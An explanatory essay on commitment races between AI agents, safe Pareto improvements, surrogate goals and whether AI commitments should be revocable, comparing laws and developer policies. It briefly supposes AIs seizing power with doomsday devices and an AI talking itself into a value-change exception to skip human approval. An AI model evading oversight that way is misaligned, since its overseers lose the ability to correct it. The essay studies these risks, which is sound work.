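The Center focuses instead on reducing the damage when the demands clash, without changing the demands themselves. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe* Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that everyone ends up at least as well off, whatever strategies they were going to use. Nobody has to predict how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

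One example is a simulated war. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour the result. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a war would destroy 40 of that, and each AI has an even chance of winning whatever remains. Each then gets 30 on average from a real war and 50 from a simulated one. The AIs don't need to agree on a fair division, which Kokotajlo's two AIs can't do.

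Making conflict less destructive can change how the parties bargain. Suppose A has locked in a demand for 60. If the alternative is a real war, B does better to accept the remaining 40 than to fight for an average of 30. If the war is only simulated, B can expect 50 from fighting, so B refuses. A then gets 50 on average instead of 60, and would be better off without the simulation. The AIs therefore have to commit to bargaining as if conflict were as destructive as a real war.

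*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to do this in a version of Chicken. Each player privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices together. They have already made a binding agreement about what they will do for each combination.

| What they choose | Ordinary payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement (A, B) |
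|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

The extra value comes from a third option, in which B concedes completely. A then gets 8 and B gets nothing, so B would never choose it alone. Under the agreement, B concedes and A gives B part of the 8, unless both have written "dare". In that case they draw lots, crashing with probability 5/12 and swerving otherwise.

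The agreement keeps some risk of a crash because, if writing "dare" were safe, both players would always write it, and a player who had expected the other to swerve would lose out. The agreement moves every payoff exactly halfway to 5, so the players face the same choice with smaller stakes. In the balanced equilibrium, each dares one time in six with or without the agreement. Actual crashes fall from 1 in 36 to about 1 in 86, and each player's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

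Payments can't produce a safe improvement in every conflict. In the earlier Chicken game between two drivers, where the payoffs are 1, 0, −1 and −5, every outcome except a crash already has the highest possible total. Payments between the drivers can't improve those outcomes for one without hurting the other, and making only the crash less harmful would encourage both to drive on. The conditions that Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove therefore rule out using payments to produce a safe improvement that keeps this game's structure.

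They suggest that the drivers bring in an outsider and agree that if both write "drive on", they will both swerve and each pay the outsider 5, which hurts them as much as the crash would have. The drivers sell the outsider the right to this money beforehand. Since both write "drive on" one time in 25, the right is worth 10/25, or 0.4. If the outsider pays that much, each driver receives 0.2, which raises their average payoff from −0.2 to 0. Nobody crashes, but the drivers need some way to make a payment that hurts as much as crashing, which is hard to imagine when a crash would be fatal.

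### Keeping the demands but not the doomsday device

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more violent example. A and B are negotiating over which values to build into a successor, and if they can't agree, each will try to seize power. They submit programs to a central server at the same time. A's program commits A to demanding a 50 percent share of the successor's values, whatever happens. B's program commits B to demanding 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B's program triggers the device.

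Now suppose that each submits what the Center calls a renegotiation program. A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80, but each program also has a clause that applies only if the other program can renegotiate too. If the demands clash, each program then proposes a fallback in which both sides try to seize power without using doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, the programs carry out the fallback. The two sides still fight, but both prefer this to the use of a doomsday device.

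The fallback benefits A only if B doesn't use it to demand more. Suppose B would have demanded 50 percent for fear of a doomsday, but demands 80 percent because the fallback makes failure less frightening. A may then be worse off than with no fallback. Other parties that foresee this will not join. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and insurers face it when insured drivers take more risks.

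The Center is considering two possible requirements to rule this out. The first is that an agent demand the same amount as it would have if its counterpart had refused to take part. The second is that it demand the same amount as it would have if it had known about the refusal before choosing its demand. An agent could meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 percent because it expects its counterpart to take part, and keep to 60 if the counterpart refuses, even though it would have demanded only 50 had it known. Expecting a less harmful conflict would then have led it to make a demand that raised the risk of a fully harmful one. The Center hasn't settled whether the second, stricter requirement is necessary.

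A surrogate goal, such as caring whether the threatener burns its money, also makes conflict less harmful without changing what the target gives up. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann first published it, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and called the new goal a "honeypot". The threatener should find it slightly more attractive to threaten the new goal than the original one, but the target should give in exactly as often as before.

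That balance may be hard to strike. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. If the target cares too little about the surrogate goal, the threatener will still threaten what the target originally valued, and if the target cares too much, the threatener can demand more from it.

### Whether each side would join

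Even if everyone would be better off using the same safe Pareto improvement, each party may have reasons not to adopt it. It may fear that a counterpart that also adopts it will bargain harder, or that one that doesn't will exploit its willingness to compromise. The parties may also insist on different improvements, which would put them back in the kind of dispute they were trying to avoid. For example, A might accept only a lottery based on who would have won a war, while B accepts only a fair coin toss.

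Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size and found that allowing payments between the parties made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make choosing among the improvements harder, since the parties could divide the gains in many more ways.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that submit programs able to read each other. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the employers don't meet and both get nothing.

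Each assistant may insist on its employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. They can avoid losing the meeting by agreeing to use slot 3 if they clash. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each employer, the same as giving way, so the fallback doesn't reward an assistant for holding out. A fairer-looking fallback, such as tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, would be worth 2 to each on average. An assistant that would have given way and got 1 would then hold out for the coin toss, and its counterpart would get 2 instead of 3.

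More generally, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, agents have no reason to refuse a fallback that gives each of them what it would get from its worst efficient deal. A deal is efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. If agents accept such fallbacks whenever doing so leaves them no worse off, each is guaranteed at least that much. Agents can propose a set of acceptable fallbacks, so they don't have to agree on a single outcome in advance.

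The guarantee helps only when conflict would be very bad. When the two AIs want a resource worth 100, the worst efficient deal for either is that the other takes everything, which leaves it with 0. A war that leaves each with 30 on average is better than that, so the guarantee does nothing to prevent it. If the war would also destroy things they already own and leave each at −50, the guarantee raises both to 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that agents can't always count on anything better than this guarantee, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

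### Assumptions that may not hold

The result depends on each agent knowing what every outcome is worth to the other, being able to read the other's program exactly, and choosing its own program without seeing the other's first. Each agent also has to be certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this last assumption mild, because a counterpart gains nothing by punishing an offer that doesn't make it worse off.

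The Center is less sure in its later agenda, which DiGiovanni wrote. An agent might set its demands by a crude rule, such as bargaining harder against any counterpart that uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The agenda also reports a flaw in the 2024 method, which offers the fallback to any counterpart with the right kind of program, even one that has become more aggressive. The counterpart therefore has little to lose by demanding more. The Center raises much the same objection to AIs that withdraw when demands clash. DiGiovanni thinks the fix is to offer the fallback only to counterparts that don't become more aggressive in response, but he hasn't yet confirmed that this works.

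Such a conditional offer requires agents to verify what a counterpart would have done in other circumstances, which is harder than verifying what it has done. Given Leskelä's doubts about reading modern AI systems, this could be a serious obstacle. A surrogate goal might avoid it, since a counterpart would only have to check that the agent's goals had changed. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) instead study promises whose breach others can detect by watching what happens. One type is disarmament, in which a party promises not to take certain actions.

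The most important assumption for commitment races may be that the agents choose their programs independently, since an agent races to influence the other's choice. The Center says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but that it needs to check more carefully. If safe improvements are harder to arrange when one side moves first, an AI that waits too long could lose its chance to arrange one.

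In the 60 percent example, the clash does little harm if each successor has instructions to simulate a war when the other side refuses. If the instructions are only to demand 60 percent and fight, the AIs learn of the clash too late to add that option. A developer that allowed irrevocable demands could therefore at least require each one to include a less destructive fallback.

### What a mandate would give up

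Safe Pareto improvements depend on binding commitments. Suppose two AIs simulate a war over a resource worth 100, and A loses. A gets nothing if it honours the result, but an average of 30 if it starts a real war. An AI that could freely withdraw would fight, and its counterpart, expecting this, would have little reason to agree to the simulation. Similarly, in the agreement on Chicken, A would rather keep the whole 8 than share it. A rule that made every commitment freely revocable would rule out these agreements to limit damage as well as the demands that make them necessary.

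Surrogate goals have to last too. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) raises the question of when other parties would believe that these goals will last, especially while humans are still involved. If an overseer could restore the agent's original goals at any time, threateners might have a reason to ignore the surrogate.

Requiring commitments to be revocable would also make other kinds of cooperation harder. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two AIs could each commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment, and both would then cooperate. If each can revoke its commitment after checking the other's, each does better by revoking it and cheating, so the commitments no longer secure cooperation.

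Leskelä argues that the stakes could be high. According to standard theories of international relations, states struggle to avoid war indefinitely mainly because they cannot reliably commit to peace, even when they would all prefer it. They also spend heavily on arms in case others attack, and miss out on trade that would require more trust. AIs could have the same problems if no single AI becomes dominant and no authority can enforce laws on all of them. They might avoid these problems if they were much better than states at making binding commitments.

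The same ability makes threats more effective, and it is hard to say in general which effect would be larger. If Leskelä is right that promises will usually be easier to make credible than threats, a blanket mandate would probably be a mistake. But the crude automatic devices she makes an exception for are also the most likely to be irrevocable.

Leskelä also describes how a group of AIs could jointly build a much more capable system to check whether each of them intends to keep its promises. The system wouldn't punish anyone, so AIs that disagreed about laws might still accept it. She hopes its builders would include some rules against aggression, so that nobody could use it to make extortion credible. It might be very expensive to run, and even a much more capable AI might not be able to read the others' intentions. But if it worked, it would strengthen useful promises without strengthening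 threats, whereas a general revocability mandate weakens both.

### A safety rule that backfires

The Center describes how a sensible-sounding restriction could do harm. In its example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from becoming misaligned (pursuing goals they didn't intend). Later, a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The surviving AI has no one to ask for approval, so it can never adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would protect what it values from further threats.

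The Center suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't possibly consult humans. It believes this would add very little risk of misalignment, but that depends on how reliably the AI applies the exception. An AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might persuade itself that nobody was available, or that the new goal was only a surrogate. Developers might reasonably prefer a rule without exceptions despite its drawbacks, particularly since the exception matters only after a catastrophe.

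A revocability mandate could fail in a similar way. If an AI needs a human's permission to make a commitment binding, it can't bind itself to a ceasefire when no human is available. If it can bind itself without permission but needs humans to release it, its commitments become irrevocable once those humans are gone. The drafters would need to decide what happens in each case.

The Center also warns that attempts to stop AIs from ruling out safe Pareto improvements might "excessively delay commitments that would actually support" such improvements. Partly for this reason, it prefers to look for narrow mistakes in how models reason rather than try to change their bargaining behaviour broadly.

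### Why it may still be better to wait

There is still a strong argument for postponing irreversible choices until the agents making them understand more. Some of these choices depend on questions that experience doesn't settle, such as which decision theory to follow or what to expect of agents nobody has met. An AI gets clear feedback on whether its code runs or its forecasts come true, but no comparable feedback on whether it was right to be updateless. By the time a bad commitment leads to a war, it may be too late to learn from the mistake. An AI could therefore be excellent at everything its developers can test and still commit itself to a disastrous policy.

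Ignorance can make an agent too soft as well as too aggressive. An AI that is very afraid of conflict might bind itself to accept almost any offer, because it hasn't thought of Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair ones. If it had waited, it could have been safe from most conflicts and harder to exploit. An AI that helps design its successors may also pass on its early assumptions about what a rational agent does, and the successors may then use those assumptions to judge whether it chose well.

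But waiting makes an agent wiser only if it has some idea of what would count as understanding more, and that idea may be mistaken. Suppose an AI promises to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines wisdom by its present methods of reasoning. If it later rejects those methods, the promise still binds it to them. Open-minded agents try to avoid this by revising such judgments, though opponents can sometimes exploit what these agents discover. Telling one agent to wait also won't help much unless its rivals wait too.

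An agent can postpone some commitments and make others early. Demands and threats are the best ones to postpone, because they cause the clash and an agent's idea of a fair share may change as it learns. Some protective commitments may have to come first. Surrogate goals, for instance, arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that chooses its demands before adopting the surrogate goal may ask for too much, because it knows that any threats will fall on something it doesn't yet care about. A mandate that delayed every commitment equally could therefore hold back the surrogate goal while agents informally settled on their demands.

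### What the agenda asks of developers

The Center doesn't propose a general requirement that AI commitments be revocable. It wants developers to keep the option of using safe Pareto improvements where this takes little effort, and it explicitly doesn't push for expensive or far-reaching changes to how they train AI. It suggests putting good explanations of these ideas into training data and giving AIs and their overseers a checklist of decisions that might rule the ideas out. It is also evaluating whether current models endorse rash commitments, as described in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026).

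This modesty partly reflects the Center's view that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help. Its main worry is that a hasty commitment by an early AI or a human could prevent this. The Center's expectation is hard to assess, since AIs could be very capable in general and still reason badly about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. The work is also at an early stage. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), staff reported progress on evaluations and theory but said that a shortage of people was holding them back.

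The Center acknowledges that a checklist may be the wrong tool if most of the risk comes from commitment races in general. A checklist can remind an AI to include a fallback before it locks in a demand for 60 percent. It helps much less if the AI already knows about fallbacks but believes that stopping to arrange one would let its rival commit first.

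## Existing rules that let agents' actions be undone

Some lawmakers and developers already require that people be able to stop or reverse what software does. They do this to address mistakes, fraud and unwanted side effects and to keep humans in control, not because of commitment races. The reason behind a rule largely determines which commitments it covers, who can use it and whether the parties can agree to set it aside.

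### Smart contracts that someone can stop

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes fairly close to requiring revocability. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, it covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. A carmaker might use one to release vehicle data to a repair firm whenever the firm pays. The smart contract must have a mechanism for safe termination or interruption, and its terms must match the underlying agreement. These requirements apply to vendors of applications that use smart contracts and to anyone whose work involves deploying them for others.

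According to the article, the stop function's main purpose is to prevent future accidental executions. The article sets no deadline for stopping a contract, doesn't specify who may stop it, and doesn't require anyone to reverse what it has already done. If a bug makes the carmaker's contract release the wrong files, someone must be able to stop it from releasing more, but the repair firm will still have the files already released.

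This would do little to prevent a commitment race. If an AI agent wrote a smart contract to lock in a demand for 60 percent of some resource, the article would usually not apply, because the contract wouldn't carry out a data-sharing agreement. Even where it applies, the other party may not know who can stop the contract, and a hidden power to withdraw doesn't remove the advantage of committing early.

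The requirement may not last, because the European Commission has proposed removing it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supported the deletion on the grounds that the provision was impracticable. One difficulty is that on many blockchains nobody can change a contract's code after publication, so its author has to build in the stop function from the start and decide whom to trust with it. A draft committee opinion at the European Parliament (2026) also mentioned the proposed deletion in June. A month later, Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* described the member states' compromise text on the wider package as still open to change.

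### Mistaken orders and stolen cards

Older rules on automated transactions mostly protect people who deal with machines. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under the act, someone who mistakenly orders 100 lamps instead of 10 from a seller's automated system can cancel the order if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly tell the seller, take reasonable steps to return the lamps and not have benefited from them. A 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts similarly lets the person withdraw the mistaken part of the message.

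Both rules protect a human who makes a mistake, but not a company whose own AI agent orders too many lamps. They also don't cover dealings between two agents.

Credit-card law gives consumers longer to act. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the US federal law that lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. They generally have 60 days after the card issuer sends the statement. This protection applies whether or not the seller used an AI agent, but only if something went wrong with the charge. A company that deliberately tells its agent to hold out for 60 percent has not made a mistake or been defrauded.

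Letting people reverse transactions also creates problems for the other side. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that online merchants may find it hard to predict demand if the share of orders that customers reverse varies a lot. Free cancellation could even encourage agents to hurry. An agent that can cancel hotel bookings without charge might reserve rooms in ten hotels as soon as they become available and cancel nine of them later. No one is bound, but the agent risks little by acting first because it can cancel.

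### What developers tell their agents

AI developers have their own reasons to avoid irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, told agents to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to choose methods they could easily reverse themselves where possible. An agent asked to clear out old promotional emails, for example, might offer to archive them instead of deleting them. Before an irreversible step, the agent could make a backup, do a trial run or write down how to repair the damage if the plan failed.

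OpenAI also required agents to work within limits agreed with the user. In its example of a business trip to London, the agent proposes to spend at most $4,000 and finish booking within 24 hours. Every agreement had to include a shutdown timer. When it expired, the agent would stop until someone confirmed new limits. The stated aim was to prevent "costly misunderstandings or surprises".

Some of these restrictions would also make it harder for an agent to join a commitment race. OpenAI prohibited agents from modifying themselves or creating sub-agents without explicit authorisation, and any sub-agents had to obey requests to stop work. An agent therefore could not, without authorisation, delete its option of giving way or build a successor with a fixed demand, as in the examples from Kokotajlo and the Center on Long-Term Risk. But OpenAI listed these activities as high-risk alongside hacking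 and deception, and did not mention bargaining. Under this rule, a user could still authorise a successor with a fixed demand.

If an agent has made a commitment through a smart contract that nobody can cancel, a shutdown timer stops the agent but leaves the commitment in place. The shutdown may even make a clash harder to resolve, because the agent is no longer there to negotiate a way out.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI said it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their real-world side effects. It revised the Model Spec that October, and wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

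The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved its principle on side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can override it explicitly. He regretted the change, though he mentioned an AI model's assessment that it made little practical difference, given what users could already do. He welcomed a new section that requires models to support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. He also reports a new rule that models should not get around restrictions by delegating to others.

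Letting users override the rule makes sense if its purpose is to protect them from surprises, since someone who might lose important emails has good reason to leave the protection on. But when two companies' agents bargain, each company has a reason to turn it off, because its agent could win a larger share by locking in a demand. A rule against commitment races therefore has to apply to companies that expect to win them, whether or not they consent.

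A policy also has to be reliable enough to influence what a counterpart expects. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, warns that Claude may not always live up to it. It was also written for Anthropic's mainline models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. A policy that works most of the time can still save a lot of emails, but a counterpart that suspects it is facing one of the exceptions may still hurry to commit first.

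### Control over an agent and promises to others

Human oversight is useful for more than correcting errors, because an owner may also want to stop an agent that is doing exactly as it was told. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) approaches oversight through agency law, the law about people who act on someone else's behalf. In Kolt's example, a user asks an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform, without specifying what methods it may use, when it should ask for permission or whether it can delegate. Kolt argues that ordinary monitoring may not work well for agents that act very fast and make decisions no one can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to settle who is liable for the harm they cause.

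Control over an agent doesn't necessarily include the power to cancel its promises. An employer can usually dismiss a human agent at any time, but generally remains bound by the contracts the agent had authority to make. Otherwise, suppliers would be reluctant to deal with agents. If the same rule applied to AI, owners could shut down their agents at any time, but many of the agents' commitments would be irrevocable.

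### Commitment devices and rollbacks in the same proposal

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends both tools for making commitments and tools for undoing actions. It recommends the commitment tools because rational parties often fail to cooperate when they can't make credible promises. With these tools, agents could pledge money to a project on the condition that enough others do the same. Agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as their competitors made the same promise.

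The paper's reasons for rollbacks include undoing the actions of an agent that has malfunctioned or been hijacked, and limiting the spread of malicious messages that hijack one agent after another, by letting whoever runs the messaging system delete them. When the paper considers which tools to prioritise, it links commitment devices to cooperation problems, and rollbacks and human oversight to misuse and misalignment. It doesn't present rollbacks as a way to stop agents from racing to commit.

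A third use of rollbacks is closer to bargaining. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that an independent party will reverse the payment if one agent has manipulated the other into ignoring its restrictions. The possibility of reversal makes the deal more attractive because it protects each side against this kind of cheating. Neither side can back out just because it has found a better offer, so this arrangement damages useful promises much less than letting agents withdraw whenever they want.

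According to the paper, rollbacks and oversight are also useful immediately, even if few others adopt them. That is true when the aim is to recover from a malfunction, since a company whose agent can restore deleted files benefits whatever its competitors do. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to correct errors voluntarily. But being the only side whose commitments can be revoked is a disadvantage in bargaining, so developers may need an agreement or a law before they give up the power to commit.

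Easy rollbacks can also make people careless. If someone else bears the cost of undoing mistakes, developers might put less effort into oversight, and users might watch their agents less closely. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests insurance terms that make users pay part of this cost. A charge for withdrawing a commitment could discourage reckless demands in the same way.

### Where the race argument does appear

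*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, describes an "arms race" between providers, which differs somewhat from Kokotajlo's race between agents. Providers could spend years building assistants that can commit themselves ever more firmly, whereas two of Kokotajlo's agents might each lock in a demand within moments of starting to think about the other. A limit on how firmly assistants can bind themselves would directly address the providers' competition, but a waiting period would not, because an assistant could make an equally firm commitment afterward.

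*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 survey, warns that people may hand decisions to AIs to make their threats more credible. Competition could then gradually weaken human control, even if everyone involved would prefer to keep it. This is probably the best reason to think that a rule about oversight would also help with commitment races. But the rule would have to stop owners from giving up their power to intervene, not just give them that power.

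None of these laws, policies and proposals uses commitment races to justify a general revocability mandate. The Boomerang protocol does derive a rule from commitment races, but that rule is only a waiting period. Supporters of a race-based mandate therefore can't cite the existing rules as precedents. The lack of precedent doesn't refute the race argument. Mistaken orders and card fraud are familiar problems with identifiable victims, while the evidence that AI agents would race to commit is still indirect.

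### The same demand under four kinds of rule

Suppose two companies can save $100,000 by sharing a warehouse, and their AI agents negotiate how to split the savings. Each company tells its agent to demand $60,000 and to publish a smart contract under which the company forfeits $50,000 if it accepts less. Neither agent sees the other's contract until it has published its own. Accepting the remaining $40,000 would leave either company $10,000 worse off than no deal, so they don't share the warehouse.

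Four different reasons for making commitments revocable would lead to different outcomes.

| Reason for the rule | Who could withdraw the demand | Would it help here? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | A party that made a mistake | No, both demands were deliberate |
| Protecting consumers | A customer | No, both parties are companies |
| Human oversight | Each agent's own company | Yes, if at least one company chooses to withdraw |
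| Preventing races | Either side, under a rule that both know about and neither can waive | Yes, and it would also reduce the incentive to commit early |

An error-correction rule would help only if the agent had made a mistake, such as demanding $60,000 when its company had told it to ask for $50,000. A consumer-protection rule might apply if one party were a private customer, but it would probably release the customer from a purchase rather than the company from its demand.

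Human oversight would help a good deal if withdrawing also cancelled a company's $50,000 forfeit. Each company could then insist on $60,000 or settle, and if both settled, they would get $50,000 each. In equilibrium they would fail to reach a deal only 4 percent of the time, by the same calculation as for two AIs that each demand 60 percent of a resource. But a company could still gain $10,000 by committing early if the other expected it to be slow to withdraw. It could also promise the other company's agent that it would never intervene, and perhaps give up the power to do so.

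A rule designed to prevent races would have to cover both companies and prohibit them from giving up that power. In other respects it could be much narrower than the existing rules, applying only to demands and threats that one party makes before the other has agreed to anything. It wouldn't need to cover deleted emails, mistaken orders, stolen cards or most contracts. If one company promises to pay for the warehouse's refrigeration and the other accepts, both want the promise to be binding, and neither is using it to force the other to give way.

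It would also need a different time limit. Giving a cardholder 60 days to notice a fraudulent charge is reasonable because the bank can still return the money. The two companies, however, need to withdraw their demands while there is still something to divide. If the warehouse's owner will lease it to someone else after a week, a 60-day right to withdraw helps only if they discover the clash and withdraw within the first seven days.
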